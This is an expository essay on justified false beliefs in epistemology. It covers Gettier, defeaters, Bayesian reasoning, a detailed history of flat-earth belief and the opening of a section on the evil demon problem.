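# Justified False Beliefs: How Widely Shared Beliefs Can Be Reasonable and Still Turn Out Wrong

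## Justification, truth and how support for a belief can be lost

In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief, a justified false belief is one that a person holds on good grounds but that is untrue. Possible examples from history include the beliefs that the earth was flat, that spirits caused illness and that bad air caused cholera. The falsity of these beliefs does not by itself show that the people who held them were unreasonable. Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether they were, because anyone who knows the right answer can easily assume that the wrong one came from carelessness.

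Philosophers call a belief *justified* when it meets the standard for reasonable belief. They disagree about what that standard is, and the disagreement affects the verdict on almost every historical case. More of them agree that a justified belief can be false, and that further information can undermine good support for a belief.

### Believing something false for good reasons

The modern discussion goes back to Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), which attacked the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Before giving any counterexamples, Gettier stated two premises. The first was that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second was that if someone is justified in believing one thing, sees that it entails another, and accepts the other for that reason, then they are justified in believing the other too.

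In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and, without realising it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, and he has good reason for it, but he does not know it. Most discussion of the case concerns that lucky conclusion, but Smith's initial belief that Jones would get the job is just as instructive, because it was false even though the president's word was an excellent reason to hold it.

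Gettier did not argue for his first premise, that a person can be justified in believing something false, and most epistemologists have accepted it. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* shows why. Someone in the late 1700s might understand Newtonian physics, find Newton's arguments convincing and hear every physicist of the day endorse them. That person seems entirely reasonable in believing that Newton's physics is true, although Einstein later showed otherwise. The view that a belief can be justified by evidence that does not guarantee its truth is called *fallibilism*.

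Julien Dutant (2015) argues in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* that the definition Gettier attacked, knowledge as justified true belief, was not the traditional one, although textbooks usually describe it that way. He says that until the mid-twentieth century Western philosophers thought of knowledge as belief with a discernible mark of truth, a feature that only true beliefs can have and that an attentive thinker can always recognise. Descartes's "clear and distinct" ideas are the model. Some of the evidence is chronological. In 1960 Gilbert Ryle still wrote in an encyclopedia that knowledge, on the traditional view, was an infallible state of mind. Anthony Quinton presented justified true belief as the traditional view in another encyclopedia only in 1967, four years after Gettier's paper. Roderick Chisholm, one of Gettier's targets, had proposed the definition in the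 1950s as his own.

The negative half of this case is strong. Dutant offers the positive half, that virtually every earlier Western philosopher shared one infallibilist conception, as a bold hypothesis for others to test. Some sceptics had long allowed that people are justified in believing much that they do not know, so the case does not show that fallible justification was a twentieth-century invention. The new idea in the 1950s was that fallible support, together with truth, is enough for knowledge.

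### Support that holds other things being equal

If justification is fallible, it can also be lost. Thomas Senor (1996) illustrates this with three cases in *The Prima/Ultima Facie Justification Distinction in Epistemology*. Chuck believes that Mary dislikes chicken because she once ordered lamb when chicken was on the menu. Alice looks across the quad in good light and takes a distant figure to be her colleague Ed, although she justifiably believes that Ed will be in France for another six months. Buck opens a classroom door, turns on the light, sees a lectern ten feet away and believes there is one in the room.

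Buck's belief is justified. Chuck's and Alice's are both unjustified, but in different ways. Chuck never had much of a reason for his belief, since many things lead people to order lamb. Alice had the kind of reason that normally suffices, but something else she believed cancelled it. Senor says that her belief is *prima facie* justified without being *ultima facie* justified. It has support that would make it justified if nothing else counted against it, but it is not justified once everything relevant is considered. Buck's belief is justified in both senses and Chuck's in neither.

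Senor expresses the idea as a schema. A belief is prima facie justified if and only if it stands in the right relation to a state or process that would make it ultima facie justified if no other state or process were relevant. The schema deliberately leaves open what the supporting state or process is and what relation the belief must have to it, so people with quite different theories of justification can all accept it.

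According to Senor, Alice has prima facie justification but lacks ultima facie justification from the moment she forms the belief. The literal meaning of *prima facie*, "at first sight", wrongly suggests that she was justified until she remembered that Ed was in France, so "other things being equal" would be a better label. She even has prima facie justification for two contradictory beliefs, that Ed is across the quad and that he is not. Similarly, people in the past who already had strong contrary evidence when they formed a belief were in Alice's position from the start, however natural the belief looked, while those whose contrary evidence arrived a century later were in Buck's.

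The wider idea of support that can fail in this way has roots outside epistemology. In its history of the idea, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* cites W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 of prima facie obligations, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed in 1949 that special circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the standard definition is met.

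### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A *defeater* is anything that takes away a belief's justification. John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. For example, a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight to the touch, which is a reason to think it is not bent. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief's basis is unreliable. For example, someone sees a vase that looks red, then notices that the only lamp in the room is red. The lamp removes their reason for thinking the vase is red, but it isn't evidence that the vase is some other colour, since red vases also look red in red light.

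Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses an example to show how rebutting and undercutting defeaters interact. A person has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells the person that some are not. His testimony is a rebutting defeater, so the person should give up the conclusion, even though the earlier observations were accurate. Next Simon, whom the person trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon gives no evidence about swans, but he undercuts Herbert's testimony, which makes the original conclusion reasonable again. So a defeater can itself be defeated, and a belief can regain the support it had lost.

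Conflicting evidence can be evenly balanced. Pollock imagines people in a windowless room who hear from one reliable person that it is raining and from another, equally reliable, that it is not. With nothing more to go on, they should form no belief about the weather. Defeat can also be partial. Matthew McGrath points out in *Undercutting Defeat* that it includes cases where support for a belief shrinks as well as cases where it disappears.

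Whether a defeater must itself be justified remains in dispute, and the answer bears on how to judge past believers. Suppose a man with perfect eyesight becomes convinced, for no good reason, that his eyes are failing. Senor notes that a theorist concerned with the believer's own perspective may count this conviction against the beliefs he forms by sight, while a theorist concerned with likely truth may give it no weight.

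Another question is whether a fact can defeat a belief when the believer has never heard of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, philosophers usually distinguish between preventing a belief from being knowledge and making it unjustified. Suppose Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts, happens to look at one of the few real barns, and believes that he sees a barn. The fakes prevent him from knowing this, but his belief is still justified because he has no idea they are there. It is harder to judge a case in which you believe a friend is in Italy while unopened letters from him, postmarked San Francisco, sit on your table. Some philosophers would count the letters against your belief because they are so easy to check, while others would count only evidence you have actually taken in. Evidence that people had, or could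 have obtained with the means open to someone in their time and place, is their *available evidence*. How far it extends is often the hardest thing to settle about a historical belief.

### What supplies the support

Defeaters take support away. Philosophers give three main accounts of what provides it in the first place.

In *Evidentialism*, Richard Feldman and Earl Conee (1985) hold that an attitude towards a claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspended judgement, is justified for a person at a given time exactly when it fits the evidence the person has at that time. Someone looking at a green lawn in daylight is justified in believing that there is something green ahead, and someone tasting sugar is justified in disbelieving that it is sour. Nobody has any evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is odd or even, so the justified attitude is to suspend judgement. Justification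 does not depend on how the person got the evidence or on whether the belief is true.

Michael Huemer's *phenomenal conservatism* bases justification on how things seem. According to *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (Huemer 2007), if something seems true to a person who has no defeaters for it, that alone gives the person at least some justification for believing it. Things can seem true through memory, intuition and awareness of one's own mind as well as the senses. A seeming is different from a belief, since a stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. The view makes ordinary beliefs easy to justify, but critics think it makes some others too easy to justify. Huemer's survey of the debate, *Phenomenal Conservatism* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the case of Jill, who decides for no good reason that Jack is angry and therefore sees anger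 in his neutral face. Jack now looks angry to her, so on this view a groundless belief has helped produce its own support. Some defenders reply that Jill is at fault but that her belief is still reasonable, given how Jack looks to her. The objection also has force when people's upbringing has shaped how things look to them.

Alvin Goldman argues in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a view called *reliabilism*. He observed that good reasoning, memory and ordinary perception yield justified beliefs and tend to produce truth, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation yield unjustified beliefs and tend to produce error. A man who gets a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified than one who glimpses it far off, because close looks are less often mistaken. Goldman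 does not require the process to be perfect, so he accepts that some justified beliefs are false. Since no method of inference can be expected to turn falsehoods into truths, he requires only that it usually yield true conclusions from true premises, and that the premises themselves be justified. A justified but false belief can therefore lead, through several steps of sound reasoning, to other false beliefs that are also justified.

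Goldman saw that a reliable origin is not quite enough to justify a belief. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and that the memories are spurious. He ignores them and keeps his beliefs. His memory is working well, yet his beliefs seem unjustified. Goldman therefore adds the requirement that the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief. He then wonders whether scientific procedures were "available" to people in pre-scientific ages, and gives no direct answer. He does say that a belief can be justified even if gathering more evidence would have changed it, and that he has in mind simpler processes, such as recalling what one already knows and working out what it implies. On this reading, people in the past had to make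 good use of what they had, but were not at fault for lacking methods that had yet to be invented.

These accounts reflect a more general division between internalists and externalists. *Internalists*, including phenomenal conservatives, think that justification depends only on the believer's own mental states or perspective. *Externalists*, including reliabilists, think that facts outside that perspective can matter too. Suppose two people recall a telephone number with equal confidence, but one has an excellent memory for numbers and the other a terrible one, and neither has ever had occasion to find out. Internalists will say that the two are equally justified, while reliabilists will say that only the first is. The disagreement is sharpest over the thought experiment of a thinker deceived by a demon, which also challenges the minority who hold the *factive view*, that no false belief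 is justified. Goldman himself later distinguished strong from weak justification, and the weak kind covers people who blamelessly rely on a bad method.

### How often good support misleads

Fallibilism allows that well-supported beliefs are sometimes false. Probability theory makes it possible to say how often. Bayes's rule, a theorem about how evidence should change the probability of a claim, takes its simplest form when one works in odds:

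posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the new evidence comes in. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose a woman wonders whether a colleague has gone home and thinks it as likely as not, so her prior odds are 1:1. She then notices that his coat is missing from its hook. The hook is empty 90 per cent of the time when he has gone home and 10 per cent of the time when he is still in the building, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying her prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9:1, a probability of 90 per cent, and she reasonably believes that he has left. If the figures are right, about one in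 ten beliefs with exactly this much support are false, and she cannot tell from her reasoning whether hers is one of them.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) gives a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result raises the odds of sickness to 3:4, a probability of about 43 per cent, so the patient is still more likely to be well than sick.

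Odds also show how support for a belief can be defeated. Suppose the woman hears what sounds like her colleague's voice down the corridor, which is nine times more likely if he has stayed. This is a rebutting defeater, and it lowers the odds that he has left from 9:1 back to 1:1. Suppose instead that she meets an undercutting defeater, learning that a cleaner moved every coat in the office that afternoon. The empty hook is now just as likely whether he has left or not, so its likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the odds again return to 1:1.

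The figure of one in ten holds only if the prior odds and the likelihoods are accurate, and reasonable estimates of these can still be wrong. It also applies only to separate beliefs with separate evidence. If forty people in the office see the same empty hook and conclude that the colleague has left, they will all be right or all be wrong. The same is true of a belief that a whole society holds on the same evidence, so the number of people who share it adds much less assurance than it seems to.

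Whether high probability alone justifies a belief is another open question. Pollock considers a fair lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, but one must win, so a person who concludes that every ticket will lose contradicts what he knows about the lottery. Pollock argues that one may believe each ticket is very unlikely to win, but should not conclude that it will lose. Ordinary beliefs raise a milder form of the same difficulty. Someone with ten independent beliefs, each 90 per cent likely to be true, has only about a 35 per cent chance of being right about all of them.

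### Three questions to ask of any belief

Whether a belief was true, whether it was justified and whether the believer is to blame for holding it are separate questions that can have different answers. Arguments about people in the past often go wrong by treating an answer to one as an answer to another. Smith's belief that Jones would get the job was false but justified. Chuck's belief about Mary and chicken might turn out to be true, but it would still be unjustified.

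Blame is the concept that people most often confuse with justification. Feldman and Conee describe a paranoid man who believes, with no evidence, that someone is spying on him, because of a craving for attention that he cannot control. His belief is unjustified, but he does not deserve blame for it because he could not help it. In moral philosophers' terms, he has an *excuse*, a reason not to blame him for falling short of the standard, whereas a justification would show that he had met it.

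Hilary Kornblith, a critic of evidentialism, imagined a headstrong young physicist so absorbed in his own success that he fails to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection to his theory. Kornblith concludes that the physicist's belief in the theory is no longer justified. Feldman and Conee disagree. They argue that if he never heard the objection, his evidence has not changed and his belief is as justified as it was before, though his character as an inquirer deserves criticism. They and Kornblith differ over whether careless inquiry makes a belief unjustified or reflects badly only on the person who holds it. The same question arises whenever a whole profession has failed to listen to a dissenter.

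*Epistemic blame* is criticism of a person for believing badly, and it differs from moral blame for acting badly. Feldman and Conee grant that a vicious belief, one that leads people to do vicious things, can fit the evidence of the person who holds it. Such a person would have met the standard for reasonable belief but could still be morally to blame for what he did to other people.

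## The flat earth

People often cite belief in a flat earth as the plainest example of past ignorance. The belief is false, but the evidence against it reached different people at very different times, so whether believers were reasonable depends on who they were and what they could have found out.

### Who believed it

Rees notes in *Did people in ancient times believe the Earth was flat?* that the Babylonians and the Egyptians seem to have described the world as flat. Greek thinkers before about 400 BCE did too, in very different versions, which are collected in Kiwi Hellenist's *Ancient flat-earthers* (2016), a survey on a classics blog. Anaximander, in the early sixth century BCE, pictured a short column, a third as deep as it is wide, with people living on one of its flat ends. Archelaus, about 450 BCE, pictured a shallow dish, to explain why the sun rises at different times in different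 places. Archelaus was at least trying to account for evidence, though on a dish the sun would rise first for people in the west, because light coming over the eastern rim would reach the western side first.

In China the belief lasted much longer. Wu (2023), in *The Search for the Tang Royal Domain (Wangji 王畿)*, dates its end to the seventeenth century. Chinese astronomers argued over whether the sky was an umbrella above the earth, a sphere around it or endless empty space, but nearly all of them thought the earth was flat or slightly bulging.

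Educated Europeans in the Middle Ages knew the earth was round. The English monk Bede, writing about the calendar in the eighth century, explained that it is round like a ball and not merely like a shield. The story that Columbus had to overcome a general belief in a flat earth comes from Washington Irving's 1828 biography, and anti-Catholic writers repeated it through the nineteenth century. According to Kiwi Hellenist, Columbus knew the earth's shape but underestimated its size. He expected to reach Asia within 5,000 km, when the true distance is over 22,000 km, because he made Eurasia about 40 per cent too wide and accepted a figure for the earth's circumference that was 28 per cent too small.

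Some Christian writers did reject the round earth. Lactantius mocked the idea around 300 CE, and a group of fourth- and fifth-century preachers, most of them from Syria, argued from the Bible that the earth was flat. In the sixth century, an Alexandrian monk named Cosmas modelled the world on the ark of the covenant. All this evidence comes from people who wrote books, so we can learn little from it about what farmers thought. People also make the opposite mistake. For example, Smithsonian magazine's headline *Not Even the Greeks Thought the World Was Flat* is wrong about the first few centuries of Greek thought.

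### What the eye can tell

Imagine a level line that touches a smooth ball of radius R at an observer's feet. At a distance d along the line, the surface of the ball lies below it by about

drop = d² / 2R

The earth's radius is about 6,371 km, so its surface drops about 8 cm below a flat plane after 1 km and 2 m after 5 km. On land, ordinary bumps and hollows hide changes of that size. In *The Relativity of Wrong*, Asimov (1989) adds that the earth does not look flat, because it is full of hills and ravines. People had to imagine the bumps evened out to think it was flat, and he suggests that the great plain of the Tigris and Euphrates and the surface of still water encouraged the Sumerians to do so.

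By Bayes's rule, the flat look of a calm lake favours a flat earth only if the lake is more likely to look flat on a flat earth than on a ball. It would certainly look flat on a flat earth, but it would also look flat on a ball as big as ours, at least to someone standing on the shore. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the observation barely changes the odds.

The fact that the ground looks flat is evidence against a small ball. If the earth's radius were 10 km, the ground would fall away by 50 m in the first kilometre and everyone would notice. So flat-looking ground gives some support for a flat earth to a person who has no idea how large a ball might be. Suppose she starts with even odds between a flat earth and a ball, and thinks a ball is as likely as not to be small enough for its curve to show. Ground that looks flat is then twice as likely on a flat earth as on a ball,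 so her odds on a flat earth rise to 2:1. This support is weak, yet most people never thought to doubt that the earth was flat.

Greek flat-earthers had a cleverer argument, which Aristotle reports in *On the Heavens*, written about 350 BCE. They said that the horizon cuts the half-risen sun in a straight line, whereas a round earth should cut it in a curve. Aristotle answers that the curve would look straight because the sun is so far away and the earth is so large. His answer is an undercutting defeater, because the line would look straight whether the earth was flat or round.

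The better support for a flat earth lay in the prior odds, because flatness seemed to explain why the earth doesn't fall. Aristotle says that only a complacent mind would not wonder why the whole earth stays put when loose earth falls, and falls faster the more of it there is. Anaximenes, Anaxagoras and Democritus had argued that a flat earth sits like a lid on the air beneath it, which cannot escape. They could point to the water-clock, in which trapped air holds back the water. Aristotle objected that their argument depended on the earth's size and would work equally well for a large ball.

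A round earth raised another difficulty, since people on the far side ought to fall off. Solving this required a new idea about weight, that heavy things move towards a centre and not simply downwards. Anaximander and Archelaus, who both believed the earth was flat, supplied parts of that idea. Until someone had put it together, a person could reasonably think a round earth very unlikely, or never think of it at all.

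An early Babylonian who believed the earth was flat was probably justified, but less because the earth looks flat than because no available alternative seemed better. A reliabilist might hesitate, because generalising from a few miles to the whole world resembles the hasty generalisation that Goldman counted among unreliable processes. But the same method works well enough for fields, lakes and deserts, so the reliabilist's verdict depends on how broadly one describes the process.

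### The height of the sky and the size of the earth

Some flat-earthers did careful geometry. The Chinese *Zhoubi suanjing*, or *Gnomon of Zhou*, is a collection of astronomical and mathematical writings. Most scholars have dated its compilation to about 100 BCE, but Morgan (2018) argues for the first or second century CE in *A Radical Proposition on the Origins of the Received Mathematical Classic*. Its main instrument is a gnomon, an upright stick 8 chi (a little under 2 m) tall. Its main premise is that the stick's noon shadow changes by one cun (a tenth of a chi) for every 1,000 li (about 416 km) traveled north or south.

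The calculation, which University of Maryland's *Zhou bi suan jing Problem Set* takes from Christopher Cullen's translation, starts by waiting for a day when the noon shadow is 6 chi long. Six chi is 60 cun, so the place where the sun stands directly overhead must be 60,000 li to the south. The stick and its shadow form two sides of a right-angled triangle. The sun's height above the earth and the distance to the point beneath it form a larger triangle of the same shape, so

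height of sun / 60,000 li = 8 chi / 6 chi

and the height is 80,000 li, about 33,000 km. The third side of the large triangle, from the observer to the sun, is 100,000 li. A bamboo tube 80 cun long and 1 cun wide exactly frames the sun, so the sun's width is one eightieth of its distance, or 1,250 li.

A 6-chi shadow makes the arithmetic simple, but any shadow gives the same height for the sun. At midsummer the shadow is 1.6 chi, which puts the overhead point 16,000 li away and the sun 80,000 li up. On a flat earth, a stick of height h at a distance x from the point beneath the sun casts a shadow of about hx/H, where H is the sun's height. Equal distances therefore add equal lengths of shadow, and for an 8-chi stick, a rate of 1 cun per 1,000 li is equivalent to a sun 80,000 li high.

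The conclusion therefore depended on the figure of 1,000 li, which was badly wrong. Near Luoyang at midsummer, the shadow changes by one cun in about 77 km, or 185 li, and the rate varies with season and latitude. Li (2015) reports in *Gnomons in Ancient China* that the compilers of the *Zhoubi* filled in the shadow lengths for dates between the solstices in equal steps from the midsummer value to the midwinter value, instead of measuring them. The geometry meets Goldman's standard, but the conclusion is only as well justified as its premise. A student who learned the shadow rule from a revered classic had some reason to trust it, but astronomers with the means to check it had less excuse.

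Eratosthenes, who directed the library at Alexandria in the third century BCE, began from nearly the same observation but assumed that the earth was round. His own account is lost, but *The Two Earths of Eratosthenes* (Carman and Evans, 2015) reconstructs it from a summary by a later writer, Cleomedes. At noon on midsummer's day, the sun is directly over Syene, in southern Egypt, and an upright stick there has no shadow. At Alexandria, which Eratosthenes took to be due north, the sun is then a fiftieth of a circle, or 7.2 degrees, from overhead. If the sun is so distant that its rays reach both cities in parallel, the angle between the cities, measured at the centre of the earth, is also 7.2 degrees. The 5,000 stadia between them must then be a fiftieth of the way round the earth, which makes the circumference 250,000 stadia.

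The accuracy of Eratosthenes' estimate of the earth's circumference depends on the length of a stadium, which historians dispute. *Eratosthenes and Pliny, Greek geometry and Roman follies* (2010) assumes the Egyptian stadium and gets 39,375 km, against a modern figure of about 40,000 km. Many ancient writers give his result as 252,000 stadia. Carman and Evans show that this number follows if the sun is 4,080,000 stadia away, a distance ancient sources attribute to him, and they suggest that he worked out a lower and an upper limit for the circumference. On a round earth, using this distance instead of treating the sun's rays as parallel changes the result by less than 1 per cent.

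### Why two stations cannot decide

The observations at Syene and Alexandria fit a flat earth equally well. Keep the 5,000 stadia and the 7.2 degrees, drop the assumption that the rays are parallel, and use the triangle from the *Zhoubi*:

height of sun = 5,000 / tan 7.2° ≈ 39,600 stadia

If the earth is flat, the sun is small and only about 6,200 km up. This height is almost exactly the radius of Eratosthenes' round earth, because for small angles both calculations amount to dividing the same distance by the same angle.

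Each theory has one unknown, which is the earth's circumference if the earth is round and the sun's height if it is flat. One measured angle determines that unknown, so both theories are certain to match the angle and the likelihood ratio is again 1. Telling them apart takes a measurement from a third station, farther away, because by then neither theory has an unknown left to adjust.

| Distance north of Syene (stadia) | Sun's angle from overhead, round earth | Sun's angle from overhead, flat earth | Difference |
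|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7.2° | 7.2° | 0° |
| 10,000 | 14.4° | 14.2° | 0.2° |
| 20,000 | 28.8° | 26.8° | 2.0° |
| 40,000 | 57.6° | 45.3° | 12.3° |

On a round earth the angle grows in proportion to distance, but on a flat one it grows more and more slowly, because the sun never sinks below the horizon. At 10,000 stadia the two predictions differ by less than half the apparent width of the sun, or about 8 mm in the shadow of a 2-metre pole. At 20,000 stadia the shadows differ by 9 cm, which is easy to see.

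Distance was harder to measure. To use the gap at 10,000 stadia, a surveyor would need to know how that distance compares with the first 5,000 to within about 1.5 per cent. At 20,000 stadia an error of up to about 7 per cent would be acceptable, but that point lies in northern Europe, where no Greek had paced out the distance. *Newton to Einstein* (2025) gives a simpler version of the test, with one stick directly under the sun, a second one step away, and a third two equal steps away. The sun stands 70 degrees above the horizon at the second stick and 50 degrees at the third. No single height of the sun over a flat earth produces both angles, but a round earth does, because each step tilts the ground by 20 degrees.

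By the sixth century, observations from the south had cast doubt on China's shadow rule. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Modern Astronomy Shaped by Ancient China's Cosmic Legacy* (2026), the scholar Liu Zhuo, who died in 610, asked the court for a national survey to test the rule, but the court refused. In 724 the monk and astronomer Yixing compared solstice shadows and the height of the pole star at sites from north to south and found the rule wrong.

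Yixing still assumed that the earth was flat. The shadow rule follows from three assumptions, that the earth is flat, that the sun stays at one height above it, and that the shadow's length changes by one cun per 1,000 li. The rule's failure shows that at least one of these is false, but not which one. Wu quotes Yixing's conclusion that the ancients measured shadows to keep the calendar in step with the seasons, not to settle arguments about the shape of the heavens. Setting those arguments aside was sensible because his emperor wanted a calendar, but it was a less impressive response to the evidence. Yixing had also studied Indian astronomy, and Indian astronomers had taught for two centuries that the earth was round. It is uncertain whether that teaching reached him, and how reasonable his position was depends partly on whether it did.

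### Evidence for a sphere, and who had it

Aristotle had two observations that required no measured distances. The first was that during a lunar eclipse, the edge of the earth's shadow is always curved. The earth must therefore be round, because only a ball casts a round shadow from every angle. A flat disc also casts a round shadow when it faces the sun squarely, but at other angles its shadow narrows to an oval or a bar, and eclipses happen with the sun in many different positions.

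The second observation was that some stars visible in Egypt and Cyprus never appear farther north, and some that never set in the north rise and set in Egypt. On a flat earth, a star above the horizon in one place would be above it everywhere. Aristotle also noticed that a short journey north or south changes which stars are visible, and inferred that the earth is not very large. He cites mathematicians who put its circumference at 400,000 stadia.

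Both observations are rebutting defeaters, though a determined flat-earther could resist the one about the stars by supposing that light travels only a limited distance. Panchenko (2024), in *Cleomedes and Wang Chong on the Size of the Earth*, attributes a system of this kind to Anaximenes and his followers, in which the sun never goes below the earth but moves too far away at night for its light to reach us. He thinks it very likely, though unproven, that this system later reached China. If he is right, Greek and Chinese flat-earthers should not be counted as two independent sources for the view.

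The proposal cannot explain an ordinary sunset. A sun 80,000 li high would have to be about 4.6 million li away to appear one degree above the horizon. That is over thirty times its greatest noon distance in the *Zhoubi*, and the sun would shrink to a speck. Morgan records that in 178 CE the scholar Cai Yong complained that the *Zhoubi*'s figures often disagreed with observations of the sky. But the rival theory Cai Yong preferred explained sunsets by having the sun pass beneath a flat earth, so sunsets alone could not refute flatness.

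Not every argument for a round earth was sound. Cleomedes tried to show that a flat earth leads to absurdity. He started from two constellations a fifteenth of a circle apart, one over Lysimachia, near the Dardanelles, and the other over Syene, 20,000 stadia away. If the ground were flat, he reasoned, the whole cosmos would be only 100,000 stadia across and 300,000 around. That would make it barely bigger than the earth, which he took to be 250,000 stadia around and only a point compared with the heavens. But the 250,000 figure comes from Eratosthenes, whose calculation assumed a round earth. A reader persuaded by this passage alone would have held a true belief for a bad reason.

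Few people knew Aristotle's arguments except those who could read them or hear them taught. Anyone can watch a lunar eclipse, but the shadow's curved edge is evidence of a round earth only to someone who knows that the earth casts the shadow. Merchants who sailed between Greece and Egypt could see the change in the stars. Sailors had another clue, since departing ships disappear hull first. Asimov credits this argument to Aristotle, but it is not among the arguments for a sphere in *On the Heavens*. The effect is hard to see with the naked eye. If a watcher's eyes are 2 m above the water, the horizon hides only the lowest 2 m of a ship 10 km away, which is about the smallest detail that sharp eyes can make out at that distance.

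A farmer in Attica in 300 BCE therefore had about as much support for his belief as his ancestors had for theirs. Epicurus was in a different position, because he taught philosophy in Athens a generation after Aristotle, yet he still held that the earth was flat. If he knew the arguments for a round earth, his evidence no longer supported his belief. If he never looked at them, Kornblith would call his belief unjustified, while Feldman and Conee might fault only his inquiry.

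### The same belief today

Modern flat-earth belief goes back to Samuel Rowbotham, a nineteenth-century English writer. Big Think notes that flat-earthers still cite his work. Smithsonian magazine describes the leading version as a disc with the Arctic at the centre and a wall of ice round the rim. In this model, a sun 32 miles wide circles 3,000 miles above the disc, and an invisible "antimoon" causes lunar eclipses. The model's inventors evidently know about Aristotle's eclipse argument, since the antimoon serves only to explain eclipses.

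If the earth were flat and the sun were 3,000 miles above Syene, the sun's angle from overhead at Alexandria would be about 9.3 degrees, not 7.2. No single height fits the measurements everywhere. At an equinox, when the sun is overhead at the equator, an observer at latitude 45 degrees who measures a stick's shadow and assumes the ground is flat will calculate that the sun is about 5,000 km up. An observer at 60 degrees will get about 3,850 km. Two people at different latitudes can check this in an afternoon by measuring shadows and comparing results by phone. In 2017, the American rapper B.o.B tried to raise $200,000, and later $1 million, to launch a satellite that would look for the earth's edge (Brazil 2020, *Physics World*).

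An ancient and a modern flat-earther may hold the same belief about the shape of the earth but differ completely in their justification for it. An ancient Babylonian had no testimony against his belief, while a modern flat-earther faces photographs from orbit, time zones and the word of nearly everyone who has studied the matter. These are defeaters for his belief, which survives only if something defeats them in turn. He usually appeals to a conspiracy. If space agencies lie, their photographs are not good evidence, much as Simon's word cancelled Herbert's about the swans.

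That reply works only if there is good reason to believe in the conspiracy. KQED's *How Ridiculous Ideas Gain Traction. We're Looking at You, Flat Earth* describes research based on interviews with flat-earthers at a conference and a study of who is susceptible to flat-earth videos. The strongest predictor was a general tendency to see conspiracies, which suggests that people were suspicious before they considered any evidence about the earth. The Conversation's *I watched hundreds of flat-Earth videos to learn how conspiracy theories spread* adds that believers build their identity around the group and trust its members over outsiders.

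Some present-day believers should be judged less harshly. If parents teach their child that the earth is flat and that schools and scientists lie, she learns both a false belief and a false reason to dismiss the evidence against it from the people she has most reason to trust. Her position resembles the Babylonian's until she is old enough to test the belief by comparing shadows with someone in another town.

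### How large the error was

Asimov wrote *The Relativity of Wrong* in reply to a student of English literature who had told him that every century's theories prove false, so present ones must be just as wrong. Asimov answered that some errors are much larger than others. A flat earth would not curve at all, while the real earth falls away by about 8 inches in the first mile. Because the earth spins, it bulges slightly at the equator, so the true figure ranges from 7.973 to 8.027 inches. Replacing the flat earth with a sphere therefore corrected an error of about 8 inches, while replacing the sphere with a slightly flattened one corrected an error of less than three hundredths of an inch. Philosophers who defend present science against its record of past mistakes similarly argue that theories can be approximately true.

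The size of the flat-earther's error depends on the question. The earth's surface drops away from a flat plane, and the drop grows with the square of the distance. It is less than a millimetre across a 100-metre building site but nearly 50 km between Syene and Alexandria. On some questions the belief was completely wrong. Asimov himself points out that a flat earth must either go on for ever or have an edge, and a round one does neither.

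The belief that the earth is flat was reasonable for so long partly because its error was small. A drop of 8 inches in a mile was hard to detect with ancient instruments, and Asimov gives this as the reason people took so long to accept that the earth is round. Being nearly right would not be enough to justify the belief, since a guess can also be close to the truth.

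## The thinker deceived by a demon

In 1983 Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen described a thinker who reasons as carefully as anyone could but is deceived by a demon and is wrong about nearly everything. Almost any real believer in a flat earth might have found the evidence against it with more effort or better luck, so a critic can always blame them for not looking. The deceived thinker has no way of discovering the truth, so this criticism doesn't apply. If that thinker's beliefs are justified, then a belief can be justified without being true and without coming from a reliable source.

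### The case and the argument

Descartes imagined a demon who deceives someone about the whole world outside their mind, and used the case to ask whether anyone knows anything. Lehrer and Cohen grant that the victim knows almost nothing about that world, but ask whether the victim's beliefs are still justified. The problem this question raises for externalists is now called the *new evil demon problem*.

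In *The Externalist's Demon*, Littlejohn (2009) tells the story with two characters. Audrey sees a book of matches, strikes one and lights her stove. Cooper has exactly the same experiences, apparent memories and thoughts, but a demon is feeding them to him in the dark, with no stove or match. Nothing he could do would reveal the difference. Many recent versions replace the demon with scientists who stimulate a brain in a vat.

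Cohen used the case against reliabilism in *Justification and Truth* (1984). If a demon were deceiving us, our perception and memory would be unreliable, and a reliabilist would have to say that none of the beliefs they produce is justified. Cohen thought this was clearly false, because our experience would be just as it is now and we would have the same reasons for our beliefs.

In *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, Littlejohn sets out the argument in three premises:

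1. Observation: the deceived thinker's beliefs lack the features that externalists require for justification, such as reliability.
2. Equality: the deceived thinker's beliefs and the normal thinker's beliefs are equally justified.
3. Sufficiency: the deceived thinker's beliefs are justified.

The conclusion is that the inner states the two thinkers share are enough for justification, and that external features are not necessary.

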